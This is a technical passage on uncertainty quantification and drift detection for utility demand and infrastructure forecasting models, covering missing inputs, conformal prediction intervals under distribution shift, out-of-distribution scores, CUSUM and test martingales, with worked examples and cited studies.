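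This is concept shift for the model, even though demand still responds to temperature as before. Such changes can also be gradual. The share of Tethys readings that arrived peaked at 84% in 2020 and fell to 40% by 2024, so a model trained on the 2020 data would by 2024 have had almost four times as many gaps in its input.

### How filled-in values hide uncertainty

A forecast made without a temperature reading deserves a wider prediction interval, but a filled-in temperature looks as exact as a measured one. Suppose the ordinary forecast error has a standard deviation of 150 MW and, when the reading is missing, the other inputs leave the temperature uncertain by 3°C, or 180 MW. The combined error is

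√(150² + 180²) ≈ 234 MW.

With normally distributed errors, a 90% interval should be ±247 MW when the temperature is known and ±385 MW when it is missing. If the reading is missing in 10% of hours and the utility uses a single width, ±261 MW gives 90% coverage overall, but coverage is 92% when the temperature is known and only 73% when it is missing.

Conformal prediction, which sets intervals from a model's past errors, has the same weakness. *Conformal Prediction with Missing Values* (Zaffran, Dieuleveut and colleagues, 2023) proved that after imputation the intervals still contain the true value as often as intended on average, whichever of Rubin's cases applies, as long as past and new records come from the same conditions. For a particular pattern of gaps, though, they can contain it much less often.

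One way to set a prediction interval when measurements are missing is to hide the same values in past records and measure the model's errors on those records. If today's forecast lacks temperature and wind, the interval comes from past forecasts made without temperature and wind. One version of this method uses only past records with no other gaps, which may leave too few. Another uses every record, but tends to make intervals too wide because some records lack additional values. The coverage guarantee assumes that values are missing completely at random, which is unlikely in a storm.

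*Mask-Conditional Conformal Prediction* (Fan, Park and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to all three of Rubin's cases. On artificial data with ten inputs, imputation followed by ordinary conformal prediction covered 90.6% of true values on average but only 61.8% for the worst pattern of gaps. The paper's method fills the gaps in past records, hides the values in them that are missing today, and gives more weight to records that resemble real ones with today's pattern. Without the weighting, coverage for the worst pattern was about 89%, so most of the improvement came from hiding the right values. The weights have to be estimated, and poor estimates can make coverage too low.

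Missingness indicators don't fully solve the problem either. *Beyond Imputation* (Fan, Vo and colleagues, 2026) combined them with imputed values on artificial data where both the average and the spread of the inputs changed with the pattern of gaps. Coverage was 84.8% against a target of 90%. The paper's own method, which uses decision trees that accept missing values directly, had coverage of 91.5%. In a test on hospital records, its coverage fell clearly short mostly for patterns that were rare in the past data. The combination of sensors a utility loses in a major storm could easily be such a pattern. None of these three studies tested its intervals on grid or water data.

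### Rules for rejecting an input

A utility can base its limits on the forecast error it is willing to accept. If its forecast changes by 60 MW per degree and it accepts 120 MW of error from temperature, the reading can be wrong by up to 2°C. If the temperature can fall by 2°C an hour, the utility can carry the last value forward for at most one hour. The table gives possible rules for the same hypothetical utility.

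| Check | Reject the input if | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Possible range | Temperature is below −40°C or above 50°C | Treat as missing before calculating any total or average |
| Sudden jump | Temperature changes by more than 8°C in ten minutes | Compare with other stations |
| Frozen value | Temperature is identical to one decimal place for an hour | Use an independent source |
| Age | The reading is more than an hour old, even if it has only just arrived | Treat as missing |
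| Disagreement | The feed differs from an independent source by more than 2°C | Find out which is wrong before using either |
| Untested gap | The model has no test results with the same inputs missing | Use the fallback forecast |

The limits have to suit the instrument. A temperature that stays the same for an hour may be suspicious, but a water meter in an empty school can correctly show no change all weekend. To check the meter, the utility needs other evidence, such as a reading taken on site. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend training staff to check a model's output against other sensors or their own senses, and to know what to do if the output is invalid.

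The utility also needs rules for when to leave a gap unfilled. Amaxilatis and colleagues did not divide a measured total into hourly estimates if the gap exceeded seven days, the counter had been reset, or the implied flow was more than 20 times the building's median. An earlier version of their program had spread totals over three months, which made guesses about individual hours look like measurements.

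Rejected readings should stay out of the training data too. ERCOT's tools, for example, retrain on the previous ten days, so a feed frozen for one day would supply a tenth of the temperatures they learn from.

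## Putting prediction intervals around a forecast when conditions change

To decide how much reserve to hold, an operator with a demand forecast of 9,000 MW needs to know how far demand could plausibly rise above it. A prediction interval is a range around the forecast, such as 8,740 to 9,260 MW, with a target for how often the true value should fall inside it. With a 90% target and hourly forecasts, the true value should fall outside the interval in about 876 hours a year. The target doesn't limit when those hours occur, so they could be scattered through the year or fall in a single stretch of about 36 days.

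Any report of coverage also needs to include the width of the intervals. Dutot, Zaffran and colleagues (2024) point out in *Adaptive probabilistic forecasting of French electricity spot prices* that a method could reach 90% coverage by giving an infinite interval nine times out of ten and an empty one the tenth time.

### Why a model's own confidence can be wrong

Some models produce intervals directly. In quantile regression, engineers can train a model to predict a level that demand will exceed only 5% of the time. Training penalizes each megawatt of demand above the prediction 19 times as heavily as each megawatt below it, so the total penalty is lowest when demand exceeds the prediction in 5% of the training examples. If conditions change, demand may exceed the prediction more or less often than that.

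Dutot and colleagues tested models that put prediction intervals around forecasts of French day-ahead electricity prices in 2020 and 2021. Before September 2021, only two kinds of model reached their coverage targets. After that, prices rose sharply and became much more variable, and none of the models reached their targets. Retraining on a moving window of recent data widened the intervals, but not enough.

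*Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) examines eight supply-chain classification tasks at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. Coverage fell by less than 1% in some tasks and by more than 70% in others. In the worst cases, the models became more confident while giving wrong answers.

### Ensembles and Bayesian methods

Engineers can measure uncertainty by the spread of forecasts from an ensemble, a group of models that forecast the same thing. A wide spread is a useful warning. In the tests of generator swings described earlier, two models differed more on every unfamiliar stressed case than on any normal one. A narrow spread is weaker evidence that the forecast is reliable, because models trained on the same data can share its gaps, as PJM's did before Winter Storm Elliott.

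An ensemble works better when its members have different weaknesses. Agrawal and O'Sullivan (2026), in *Tail reliability in probabilistic electricity price forecasts*, forecast British day-ahead prices for every hour of 2025. One of their models was a random forest, which combines many decision trees and builds its intervals from past prices in similar hours. It retains past price spikes but can't predict a price above the highest in its training data. Their neural network learned a smoother relation and was more accurate at ordinary prices. They combined these two with a standard linear benchmark and used recent results to weight the three models separately in each part of the price range. The table shows the coverage of 90% intervals, with prices and widths in pounds per megawatt-hour.

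| Method | Average width | All hours | Below £0 (149 hours) | Above £150 (123 hours) | Above £200 (52 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | £32.5 | 89.5% | 87% | 51% | 12% |
| Random forest | £36.6 | 91.7% | 70% | 76% | 71% |
| Linear benchmark | £37.4 | 89.3% | 48% | 28% | 6% |
| All three combined | £32.8 | 90.0% | 81% | 79% | 65% |

The linear benchmark's average coverage was almost exactly on target, but its intervals contained only about three of the 52 highest prices. The combination's intervals contained 34 of them and were nearly as narrow as the neural network's. A combination without the linear benchmark did equally well on those hours, so the number of models mattered less than the difference between the forest and the network.

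These figures make all the methods look somewhat worse than they were, because the hours are grouped by actual price. Even an ideal 90% interval misses some outcomes, and the outcomes above its upper bound would fall mostly among the highest prices. The comparison between methods is still informative, though it depends on only 52 hours.

Bayesian methods treat a model's parameters as uncertain. They start with a range of plausible values, narrow it as data arrive, and include the remaining uncertainty in the forecast. In principle, the interval should widen where data are scarce. For a straight-line model with little prior information, the variance of a new outcome around the forecast is approximately

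σ² × [1 + 1/n + (x − x̄)² / (n s²)],

where σ² is the ordinary error variance, n the number of training examples, and x̄ and s the average and standard deviation of the input. Suppose a utility has 1,000 hours of data with an average temperature of 20°C and a standard deviation of 8°C. At 41°C, the interval is only 0.3% wider than at 20°C. The formula includes uncertainty about where the line lies, but it assumes that the relation is still a straight line at 41°C. If demand levels off in extreme heat, the interval will be in the wrong place. More flexible Bayesian models can widen much more, but by how much depends on assumptions that engineers made before any such day occurred.

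### Split conformal prediction

In split conformal prediction, engineers train the model on one part of the past records and use it to forecast the other part, called the calibration data. Suppose this gives 199 absolute errors, which the engineers sort from smallest to largest. If the next error arises in the same way as those 199, it is equally likely to take any of the 200 possible places in the ranking. The probability that it is no larger than the 180th smallest past error is therefore

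180 / 200 = 90%.

If the 180th smallest error is 260 MW, the interval is the forecast plus or minus 260 MW. In general, with n past errors and an intended miss rate α, the half-width is the error with rank

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. With fewer than nine past errors, the rank for a 90% target is higher than n, so the interval has to be infinite.

An operator setting reserve mainly needs to know how far demand might exceed the forecast. Engineers can rank the signed errors (actual demand minus forecast) and use the 190th smallest as an upper margin. Demand should exceed the forecast by more than this margin 5% of the time.

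The method works even with a poor model, but the interval will be wide. It requires the 199 past errors and the new one to be exchangeable, which means that every order of the 200 errors is equally likely. Power systems often violate this condition. In a cold snap, for example, large errors arrive together at the end of the sequence.

Coverage can still be close to the target over a long period. In *Valid and Efficient Split Conformal Regression for Time Series*, Zhai, Cheng and Wu (2026) tested the method on 111,010 hours of day-ahead demand forecasts from New York's grid operator, covering January 2014 to August 2026. They recalculated the intervals every day from about four years of recent errors, using the older two years to set the centre of the interval and the newer two to set its width. Coverage was 89.5% against a 90% target, and the average width was 1,017 MW, or about 5.8% of the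 forecast. Coverage in individual years ranged from 83.3% in 2016, when demand fell outside the intervals in about 590 more hours than the target allows, to 93.4% in 2019.

### Coverage on average and in a particular regime

Suppose an interval of ±300 MW covers 92% of mild hours but only 52% of cold ones, and cold hours make up 5% of the calibration data. Average coverage is

0.95 × 92% + 0.05 × 52% = 90%.

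The interval meets its target while missing almost half of the cold hours. If the next month is colder and 20% of its hours are cold, average coverage becomes

0.80 × 92% + 0.20 × 52% = 84%,

even though the model performs the same as before in each kind of weather. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) identifies such changes in the mix of conditions as a general cause of low coverage.

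In *Forecast lead time and the timing of crew deployment*, Golkar, Alves de Oliveira and Alipour (2026) predicted the severity of storm-related power cuts in each US county. Hurricanes caused a severe change in conditions between their calibration and test data. They calibrated 90% prediction intervals on 2023, when no major hurricane struck the US mainland, and tested them on 2024, when three did. They then repeated the calibration separately for each type of weather.

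| Type of event in 2024 | Coverage, one calibration for all | Coverage, separate calibrations |
|---|---|---|
| Tropical cyclone | 47.6% | 79.2% |
| Flood | 58.4% | 83.8% |
| Convective storm, such as a thunderstorm | 77.7% | 87.5% |
| All events | 86.1% | 88.3% |

Calibrating separately for each type of event made the intervals 11% wider on average. A utility could not have done this in real time, because Golkar and colleagues took the event type from reports compiled afterwards. A live version would have to identify the type from the weather forecast. Coverage also varied with predicted severity, falling from 90.0% for the lowest tenth of predictions to 75.0% for the highest. Predicted severity is available in advance, so a utility could check its own forecasts for a similar drop.

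Golkar and colleagues also tried to enlarge the calibration sample by adding the year of data they had used to train the model. A model's errors are smaller on its training data than on new data, so the intervals became narrower and overall coverage dropped to 79.1%.

### Giving some past errors more weight

If cold hours are becoming more common, engineers can give past errors from cold hours more weight in the ranking. Tibshirani and colleagues proposed this in 2019 as a correction for covariate shift. Each past error receives the weight

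w(x) = P_new(x) / P_old(x),

which compares how common its inputs are now with how common they were in the calibration data. In the cold-weather example, cold hours get a weight of 0.20 / 0.05 = 4 and mild hours get 0.80 / 0.95 ≈ 0.84. Suppose that an interval of ±450 MW would cover 97% of mild hours and 62% of cold ones. The weighted average is then

0.80 × 97% + 0.20 × 62% = 90%,

so the method widens the interval from ±300 to ±450 MW. Average coverage is back on target, but the interval still misses 38% of cold hours.

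The correction works only if the relation between inputs and outcome stays the same. In a lockdown that relation changes, but the weather and calendar inputs look normal, so the weights stay close to 1 and the interval stays too narrow. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, add that engineers must know the ratio w(x) or estimate it very accurately, which is difficult before a winter whose weather is unknown. If no calibration hour reached 41°C, there are no errors at that temperature to weight more heavily.

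Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, choose the weights in advance, for example by making them smaller for older errors. They then calculate how far coverage could fall below the target:

coverage lost ≤ Σ wᵢdᵢ / (1 + Σ wᵢ).

Here dᵢ measures how much the probabilities of different sequences of errors would change if the new error swapped places with past error i. It ranges from 0, for no change, to 1. Suppose dᵢ is 0 for 99 recent errors and 0.2 for 100 older ones. If every error has a weight of 1, the loss of coverage is at most 20 / 200, or 10 percentage points, so a 90% interval covers at least 80%. If engineers reduce the weight of each older error to 0.1, the largest possible loss is 2 / 110, or 1.8 points. The weights must still add up to at least 9 for a 90% interval to be finite.

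On Australian electricity data, coverage of ordinary conformal intervals fell far below 90% for a long stretch, while coverage of the weighted version stayed close to 90%. The bound is harder to use in a live forecast because dᵢ depends on the distribution of an error that hasn't happened yet. In the first hour of an unprecedented storm, every dᵢ could be close to 1, so the bound would allow almost any loss of coverage.

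### Adaptive conformal inference

The method that Gibbs and Candès propose avoids estimating the shift. It adjusts the interval after each outcome:

new level = old level + γ × (target − miss).

The level is the share of past errors allowed to exceed the half-width, and the target is the intended miss rate. "Miss" is 1 if the true value fell outside the interval and 0 if it fell inside. The step size γ controls how fast the level changes. With a target of 0.1 and γ = 0.02, each hit raises the level by 0.002 and each miss lowers it by 0.018. The table shows a run of misses, using the same 199 past errors throughout.

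| Misses in a row | Level | Half-width |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 180th smallest error |
| 1 | 0.082 | 184th smallest |
| 2 | 0.064 | 188th smallest |
| 3 | 0.046 | 191st smallest |
| 4 | 0.028 | 195th smallest |
| 5 | 0.010 | 198th smallest |
| 6 | −0.008 | Infinite |

The largest past error limits the width of any finite interval. If a storm causes errors twice as large as any in the calibration data, the first five adjustments are too small to help, and the sixth produces an interval that is useless for setting reserve.

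Gibbs and Candès proved that over T forecasts, whatever the data, the miss rate differs from the target by at most

(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γT),

where α₁ is the starting level. In this example, the limit is 0.92 / (0.02 × T), or 46 / T. Over the 8,760 hours of a year, that is about 0.5 percentage points. Over a 24-hour storm, it is 192 percentage points, so the guarantee doesn't exclude any miss rate at all. If every finite interval missed during those 24 hours, the method would produce eight misses and 16 infinite intervals, and the operator would have no useful interval all day.

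A smaller step makes infinite intervals rarer but weakens the guarantee. With the step of 0.005 that Gibbs and Candès used in their experiments, 22 misses in a row would be needed to produce an infinite interval here, but the yearly miss rate could be 2.1 percentage points from the target.

The example also assumes that the operator learns each hour's outcome before issuing the next interval. With a day-ahead forecast, the operator issues all 24 intervals before the storm's first hour, so none of them can adapt to it.

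### Results on prices, demand and renewable output

Zaffran, Dieuleveut and colleagues (2022) tested the adaptive method on French day-ahead prices for 2019 in *Adaptive Conformal Predictions for Time Series*. That year had few price spikes, and ordinary conformal intervals covered more than the intended 90%, so they were wider than necessary. The adaptive method, with a step size of 0.01 or 0.05, gave the narrowest intervals that still met the target.

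The French prices of late 2021 were a harder test. Dutot and colleagues found that updating the calibration data alone did not restore coverage. Coverage improved when they also refitted the model just before each calibration forecast, so that the past errors came from one-day-ahead forecasts like the real ones. With this change, coverage reached the target before September 2021 and came closer to it afterwards. Adding adaptive conformal inference, with several step sizes combined, narrowed the remaining gap but did not close it. The best results came from applying this method to several models and combining them, with weights based on recent performance.

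*Error-quantified Conformal Inference for Time Series* (2025) reports that adaptive conformal inference covered 90 to 91% of electricity demand values in New South Wales with each of three forecasting models. The average interval width was infinite for all three, since even one infinite interval makes the average infinite. *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (2026) compares six later methods on half-hourly demand from the same region. Two of them had similar coverage, at 93.3% and 92.7%, but one missed at most three values in a row and the other missed as many as seven. Seven half-hours in a row could include a whole evening peak, so a utility should measure runs of misses as well as coverage.

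Zaffran and colleagues describe an earlier method by Xu and Xie that updates the list of past errors without retraining the model. It reached its coverage target on hourly wind power and solar radiation data, but a version with fixed calibration data did not. In simulations by Zaffran and colleagues, however, the method lost coverage when consecutive errors were strongly correlated. That is a concern for utilities because a misjudged weather front can make a wind forecast wrong for many hours in a row.

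Adaptive methods tend to maintain coverage by widening intervals in all conditions. *Online Localized Conformal Prediction* (2026) also accounts for how closely past conditions resemble current ones. In volatile periods, its intervals were about 8% narrower than those of adaptive conformal inference, at the same 89.0% coverage.

The British price study shows that a uniform correction may do little to improve coverage during rare price spikes. Agrawal and O'Sullivan recalculated a conformal correction for their neural network every day, using errors from the previous 60 days. It raised average coverage from 89.5% to 90.0% and average width from £32.5 to £34.1. Of the 52 hourly prices above £200, ten fell inside the interval with the correction, compared with six without it. The correction moved the bounds by the same amount for every hour of the day, but covering the spikes required a much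 larger change in a few particular hours. The random forest did better because it identified conditions similar to those of past spikes.

Adaptive thresholds have a similar weakness in contingency screening. *Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift* (Manoharan, 2026) reports that they failed under stress on two of three test grids.

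### An interval for a whole storm

A utility can calibrate its prediction intervals separately for conditions it can identify in advance, such as a forecast temperature below freezing. Because errors within a storm are correlated, the utility can treat each storm as one data point, using the storm's largest hourly error.

Suppose the model's largest errors in five past storms it was not trained on were 600, 750, 800, 1,100 and 1,400 MW. If the next storm is exchangeable with those five, its largest error is equally likely to take any of the six places in the ranking, so an interval of ±1,400 MW has a 5/6 (83%) chance of containing the true demand in every hour of the storm. This also assumes that the next storm doesn't knock out more sensors than the earlier ones did.

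A 90% interval of this kind would need nine past storms, which would take four and a half years to collect at two severe storms a year. By then, new heat pumps and data centres might have changed how demand responds to cold, so forecast errors from the oldest storms might no longer be a reliable indication of the size of future errors.

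## Detecting unfamiliar inputs and declining accuracy in operation

A utility bases its prediction intervals on past errors, so it needs to notice when conditions no longer resemble those that produced the errors. Before using a forecast, it can score how unusual the forecast's inputs are. It can also collect inputs or errors over days or weeks and test whether they have changed as a group. DataEval's *Distribution Shift*, a guide to a software library for such checks, recommends doing both. One strange reading among a week's 168 hourly readings barely affects a weekly test. If every hour is 1°C warmer than before, no single hour is unusual, but a test on a few weeks of data may find the change.

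### Scoring a single input

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input lies from the training average, allowing for the spread of each variable and for how the variables move together:

D(x) = √[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)]

Here x is the list of current inputs, μ their averages in the training data and Σ their covariance matrix. Suppose a model uses the temperature and the previous day's demand, which have a correlation of −0.8 because demand is high in cold weather. If the temperature is two standard deviations below average and demand is two above, D is 2.1. If both are two below, D is 6.3. Both inputs are two standard deviations from their averages in each case, but low demand in cold weather is rare and might come from a faulty meter. If the inputs are normally distributed, only 1% of ordinary days have a D above 3.03.

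Distance from the training average can be misleading when the training data form separate groups. If a model is trained only on summer and winter data, a mild spring day is close to the average temperature and scores near zero, even though the training data contain no such days. A nearest-neighbour score avoids this by averaging the distances from the new input to its k closest training examples. DataEval uses ten neighbours by default and sets the alarm threshold from the distances among the training examples.

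A density score estimates how rare inputs like x were in training, usually as −ln p(x). One way to estimate p(x) is to add up several bell-shaped distributions, one for each group in the data, such as summer and winter. These scores are available before the operator uses the forecast, but they cannot detect a change in a variable that engineers left out of the inputs, such as rooftop solar capacity.

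Disagreement within an ensemble can also serve as a score, which requires several models but no stored training data. In *On The Reliability Of Machine Learning Applications In Manufacturing Environments*, Jourdan, Sen and colleagues (2021) tested this kind of signal on 36 months of data from 16 ageing gas sensors. They trained models to identify six gases using half of the first ten months' data, then tested them on the remaining 26 months. Accuracy fell sharply for every model. The confidence of random forests, one kind of ensemble, also fell and stayed closest to their accuracy. The confidence of an ensemble of neural networks matched its accuracy less closely, so the value of disagreement depends on the kind of model.

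### Idaho National Laboratory's reliability score

Idaho National Laboratory, a US government nuclear research centre, has worked on a score that tells operators how far to rely on each prediction. Chen, Bao and Dinh (2023), in *Dynamic Model Agnostic Reliability Evaluation of Machine-Learning Models*, define it as

R = exp(−2D), where D = √[(x′ − x)ᵀ V⁻¹ (x′ − x)].

Here x′ is the new case and x is the nearest training example. R is 1 when they match and falls towards 0 as they move apart. Engineers choose V themselves instead of using the covariance of the data. For each variable, they decide the distance from a training example at which R should fall to 20%. R then falls to 50% at about 43% of that distance.

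The researchers tested the score on simulations of an experimental reactor in which one of two coolant pumps slows down. A neural network estimated the peak fuel temperature from the coolant flow and another temperature. The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it was within 10°C. In the training data, the pump never fell below 51.6% of its normal speed. In a separate set of more severe events, its final speed was between 0 and 38.7% of normal. The table shows the results when the system rejected every prediction with R below 0.5.

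| Simulated events | Correct, accepted | Correct, rejected | Wrong, accepted | Wrong, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to the training data | 13,825 | 931 | 635 | 4,084 |
| More severe than any in training | 6,865 | 3,783 | 400 | 3,487 |

In the severe events, filtering by the score removed 90% of the wrong predictions, which reduced the error rate among accepted predictions from 27% to 5.5%. But it also removed 35.5% of the correct predictions, and slightly more than half of all the rejected predictions were correct.

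Chen and colleagues made the neural network inaccurate on purpose so that there would be wrong predictions to reject. With a better model, an even larger share of the rejections would probably be unnecessary. Engineers can adjust the score to accept fewer wrong predictions, but it then rejects more correct ones. On the data used to tune it, the setting that accepted no wrong predictions rejected 10.5% of the correct ones. With the setting that rejected no correct predictions, 11.6% of the accepted predictions were wrong.

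The score covered only three variables, and a grid model may have hundreds. In *Investigating the Reliability of Machine Learning Predictions*, Manavi, Chen and Paglioni (2024) propose adjusting the distance for how much each input varies. Critical infrastructure is one intended use.

### Testing whether a group of inputs has changed

A two-sample test compares recent inputs with a reference set, usually the training data, and estimates how likely such a large difference would be if nothing had changed. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test uses the largest gap between two cumulative distributions:

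KS = max |F_recent(x) − F_reference(x)|.

If 30% of training hours were below 5°C but 55% of this week's hours are, the gap between the two cumulative distributions at 5°C is 0.25. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test, which uses the largest such gap, is less sensitive to changes at the extremes, where they matter most to a utility. The Anderson–Darling test gives the extremes more weight, but it can also flag harmless variation there.

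Tests that check one input variable at a time can miss a new combination of familiar values. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) avoids this by comparing whole records. It measures how similar records are within the recent sample, within the reference sample, and between the two. Operators can also train a classifier to tell recent records from reference records. If it does no better than chance on records held back from training, this test provides no evidence of a change.

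*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2019) was an early comparison of methods for detecting changes in a model's inputs. In *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) objects that most research tests detectors once, on an artificial shift, whereas companies run them every day. Suppose a utility tests 20 independent inputs daily and allows each test a 5% false-alarm rate. The chance of at least one false alarm each day is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Dividing the 5% among the 20 tests (a Bonferroni correction) reduces this to about 5%, but the utility would still have false alarms on about 18 days a year.

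Singh ran five detectors for 30 simulated days on census income data that did not change. The population stability index, a common industry measure, divides an input's range into bins and compares the share of records in each:

PSI = Σ (recent share − reference share) × ln(recent share / reference share).

With 50 records a day and the usual threshold of 0.2, the population stability index (PSI) raised an alarm on all 30 days. With 200 records a day, it did so on an average of 1.6 days. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test averaged less than half a day with an alarm at every sample size. When nothing has changed, a PSI with ten bins averages roughly 9/n for n records. For the 24 hourly records in a day, that is 0.375, well above the threshold. A utility would therefore need more than a week of hourly data to use the PSI at its usual threshold.

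MMD also raised few false alarms, but it almost never detected the changes Singh then introduced into one input. Singh reports that the Bonferroni correction reduced false alarms, but the published counts are identical with and without it.

### Seasons, weekends and leaks

Demand and water pressure change with the hour, weekday and season, so a two-sample test can raise an alarm when nothing is wrong. Vaquet, Hinder and Hammer (2024), in *Investigating the Suitability of Concept Drift Detection for Detecting Leakages*, studied this on a simulated water network with 29 pressure sensors. When they compared one day with the next, weekends looked like changes. With windows of two weeks or more, seasonal changes had a larger effect than a leak.

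Windows of exactly one week worked best. A classifier test detected the smallest leaks, from holes 7 mm wide, about five days after they began, and large leaks sooner. Five days could be too slow for a forecasting model, because a severe storm may be over by then.

*Unsupervised Online Detection of Pipe Blockages and Leakages in Water Distribution Networks* (Li, Malialis and colleagues, 2025) combines the two tasks. At each sensor, its system scores short runs of pressure readings to find sudden blockages. It also uses a KS test on windows of 200 half-hourly readings, about four days, to find the gradual effect of leaks. In one simulation, a pipe was blocked for 1,000 of 5,000 half-hours. Across ten locations, the share of blocked half-hours the system flagged ranged from none to all, and the number of false alarms ranged from 0 to 349. A good result at one sensor would therefore be weak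 evidence that the system works elsewhere in the network.

When the system detects a leak as a change, it retrains its model on readings from the leaking network. This keeps the blockage detector working, but the model then treats the leak as normal operation. A utility using such a system would have to investigate the alarm as well as let the model adapt.

### Adding up small errors with CUSUM

Once outcomes arrive, a utility can monitor the forecast errors directly. Control charts, which factories have long used to monitor production, do this by comparing each new measurement with its normal variation. CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, is a control chart for small changes that last. In its one-sided form, it updates a running total S after each error e:

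new S = max(0, old S + e − k).

The allowance k stops ordinary errors from building up, and the chart raises an alarm when S exceeds a limit h.

Suppose the errors in a daily noon forecast (forecast minus actual demand) average zero, with a standard deviation of 150 MW. Each day, a CUSUM chart adds the error minus an allowance k to a running total S, which cannot fall below zero. It raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold h. Engineers set k to 75 MW and h to 750 MW. New rooftop solar then makes the forecast too high by 150 MW on average. If S starts at zero, three errors of 200, 100 and 150 MW raise it by 125, 25 and 75 MW, to 225 MW. S grows by an average of 75 MW a day, so the chart takes about ten days to raise an alarm. Without the new solar, and with independent, normally distributed errors, false alarms would come about 940 days apart on average.

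A simpler rule might raise an alarm whenever one day's error exceeds 450 MW. It would give a false alarm about once every 740 days, but it would take 44 days on average to detect the solar panels. It would usually detect a sudden error of 600 MW on the first day, so a utility could reasonably use both rules.

CUSUM requires a reliable estimate of the normal spread of errors. If one weather system causes large errors for several days, S can reach the limit without any lasting change. Detecting forecasts that are too low requires a second chart with the sign of e reversed.

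In *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* (2026), CUSUM was among the fastest detectors compared. ADWIN, which compares average error on older and newer data, was also fast but raised more false alarms. The Page–Hinkley test, which is related to CUSUM, raised few false alarms but reacted more slowly. Because a more sensitive setting makes any detector faster, *What Changed?* (2026) also compares detectors after adjusting each to raise no false alarms on unchanged data.

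Gradual changes are harder to detect. In 27 test configurations with gradual change, *When to Retrain* (2026) found that the ADWIN detector never triggered retraining of a model that was already updating after every observation. The updates kept the errors too steady for the detector to find a clear difference. ERCOT's daily retraining might similarly hide a slow change from an error monitor. In *AdaptLSTM* (2026), a study of forecasting cloud computing demand, the original alarm rule never triggered because it required the error to rise by about 0.03, and the error typically rose by about 0.005.

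Few of these tests use real changes in energy data. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) includes a stream of electricity data, but at least one of its tests simulates change by swapping outcome labels.

### Checking continuously with test martingales

A utility that runs a new test every day with a 1% false-alarm rate has a 97% chance (1 − 0.99³⁶⁵) of at least one false alarm in a year. CUSUM controls the average time between false alarms, but a false alarm will still occur eventually. A test martingale limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however often the utility checks.

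The method works like a series of fair bets. An imaginary gambler starts with a stake of 1 and bets that each new forecast error will be larger than usual. Let p be the error's rank as a fraction, so that an error larger than 95% of past errors has p = 0.05. Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, use bets of the form

new stake = old stake × [1 + ε(p − 0.5)],

where ε is −1, 0 or 1. A bet on large errors uses ε = −1, so the stake is multiplied by 1.45 when p is 0.05 and by 0.55 when p is 0.95. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely and the bet has no expected profit. The probability that the stake ever reaches 100 is then at most 1/100, so an alarm at 100 has at most a 1% chance of ever being false.

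If a change makes every new error larger than 95% of past ones, the stake passes 100 and triggers the alarm after 13 outcomes. But the same bet usually loses money during a quiet period. After 100 ordinary outcomes, the stake would typically be about 0.011, and the same change would then take 25 outcomes to trigger the alarm.

Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026), in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, reduce this delay by dividing the original stake among many gamblers with different starting dates. Gamblers who have not started yet keep their share, so they lose nothing during a long quiet period. In one simulation, an earlier method took a median of 24 observations to detect an immediate change and 216 to detect a change that came after 4,000 ordinary observations. The new method was two to four times faster after such a long wait. Its delay still grows slowly with the length of the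 quiet period, and Liu, Prinster and Orabona proved that some growth is unavoidable for any method with this kind of guarantee.

The guarantee requires new observations to arise independently and in the same way as the reference data. Hourly errors in demand forecasts during a storm are not independent, so a utility might use one value per day, although the alarm would then come later. It would also have to compare winter errors with errors from past winters.

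### Waiting for outcomes

Prinster and colleagues measured how quickly their method detects harmful concept shifts on three data sets, including one on bicycle hire but none from a utility. With a 1% limit on false alarms, it took an average of 116 to 190 outcomes to detect a shift. An older method with the same limit, which counted how often true values fell outside their prediction intervals, took 537 to 803. An hourly forecast produces 116 to 190 outcomes in about five to eight days, and a daily forecast does so in roughly four to six months.

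Even a large change that needs only ten outcomes can take very different times to detect.

| Prediction | When the outcome is known | Time to collect ten outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Demand in the next five minutes | Within minutes | About an hour |
| Tomorrow's peak demand | The next day | 10 to 11 days |
| Generator failures, at six a year | When a generator fails | About 20 months |

Operators may wait even longer to learn whether a contingency-screening model was right, because the faults it assesses rarely happen. When outcomes are slow to arrive, input checks may be the only early warning, unless engineers can calculate the correct answer another way.

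### How many alarms are right

Suppose a forecast is invalid (its error is larger than the utility can accept) in 1% of the year's 8,760 hours, and a detector catches 90% of those hours but raises a false alarm in 2% of the others.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast invalid | 79 | 9 | 88 |
| Forecast valid | 173 | 8,499 | 8,672 |
| Total | 252 | 8,508 | 8,760 |

Only 79 of the 252 alarms, or 31%, are right. The false-alarm rate is low, but it applies to almost 100 times as many hours as the detection rate. In general, the share of alarms that are right is

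πs / [πs + (1 − π)f],

where π is the share of invalid hours, s the share of them that the detector catches, and f the false-alarm rate. If engineers raise the threshold so that f falls to 0.5% and s to 70%, about 59% of alarms are right, but the detector misses 26 invalid hours instead of 9.

How often an alarm is correct also depends on the weather. If forecasts are invalid in 30% of storm hours, 95% of the original detector's alarms during storms are correct. In mild weather, when 0.1% of forecasts are invalid, only 4% of alarms are correct. These figures assume that the detector's error rates are the same in storms and mild weather. A utility should check this assumption, because many valid forecasts in storms also have unusual inputs.

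### When input alarms and accuracy disagree

An unfamiliar input does not always lead to a bad prediction. In the triangle of substations, the route through B carries a third of the power that A sends. A straight-line surrogate trained on transfers of 60 to 90 MW would correctly predict 40 MW on that route for a transfer of 120 MW, although a distance score would flag the input as unfamiliar. A correct prediction does not establish that the line can safely carry that power.

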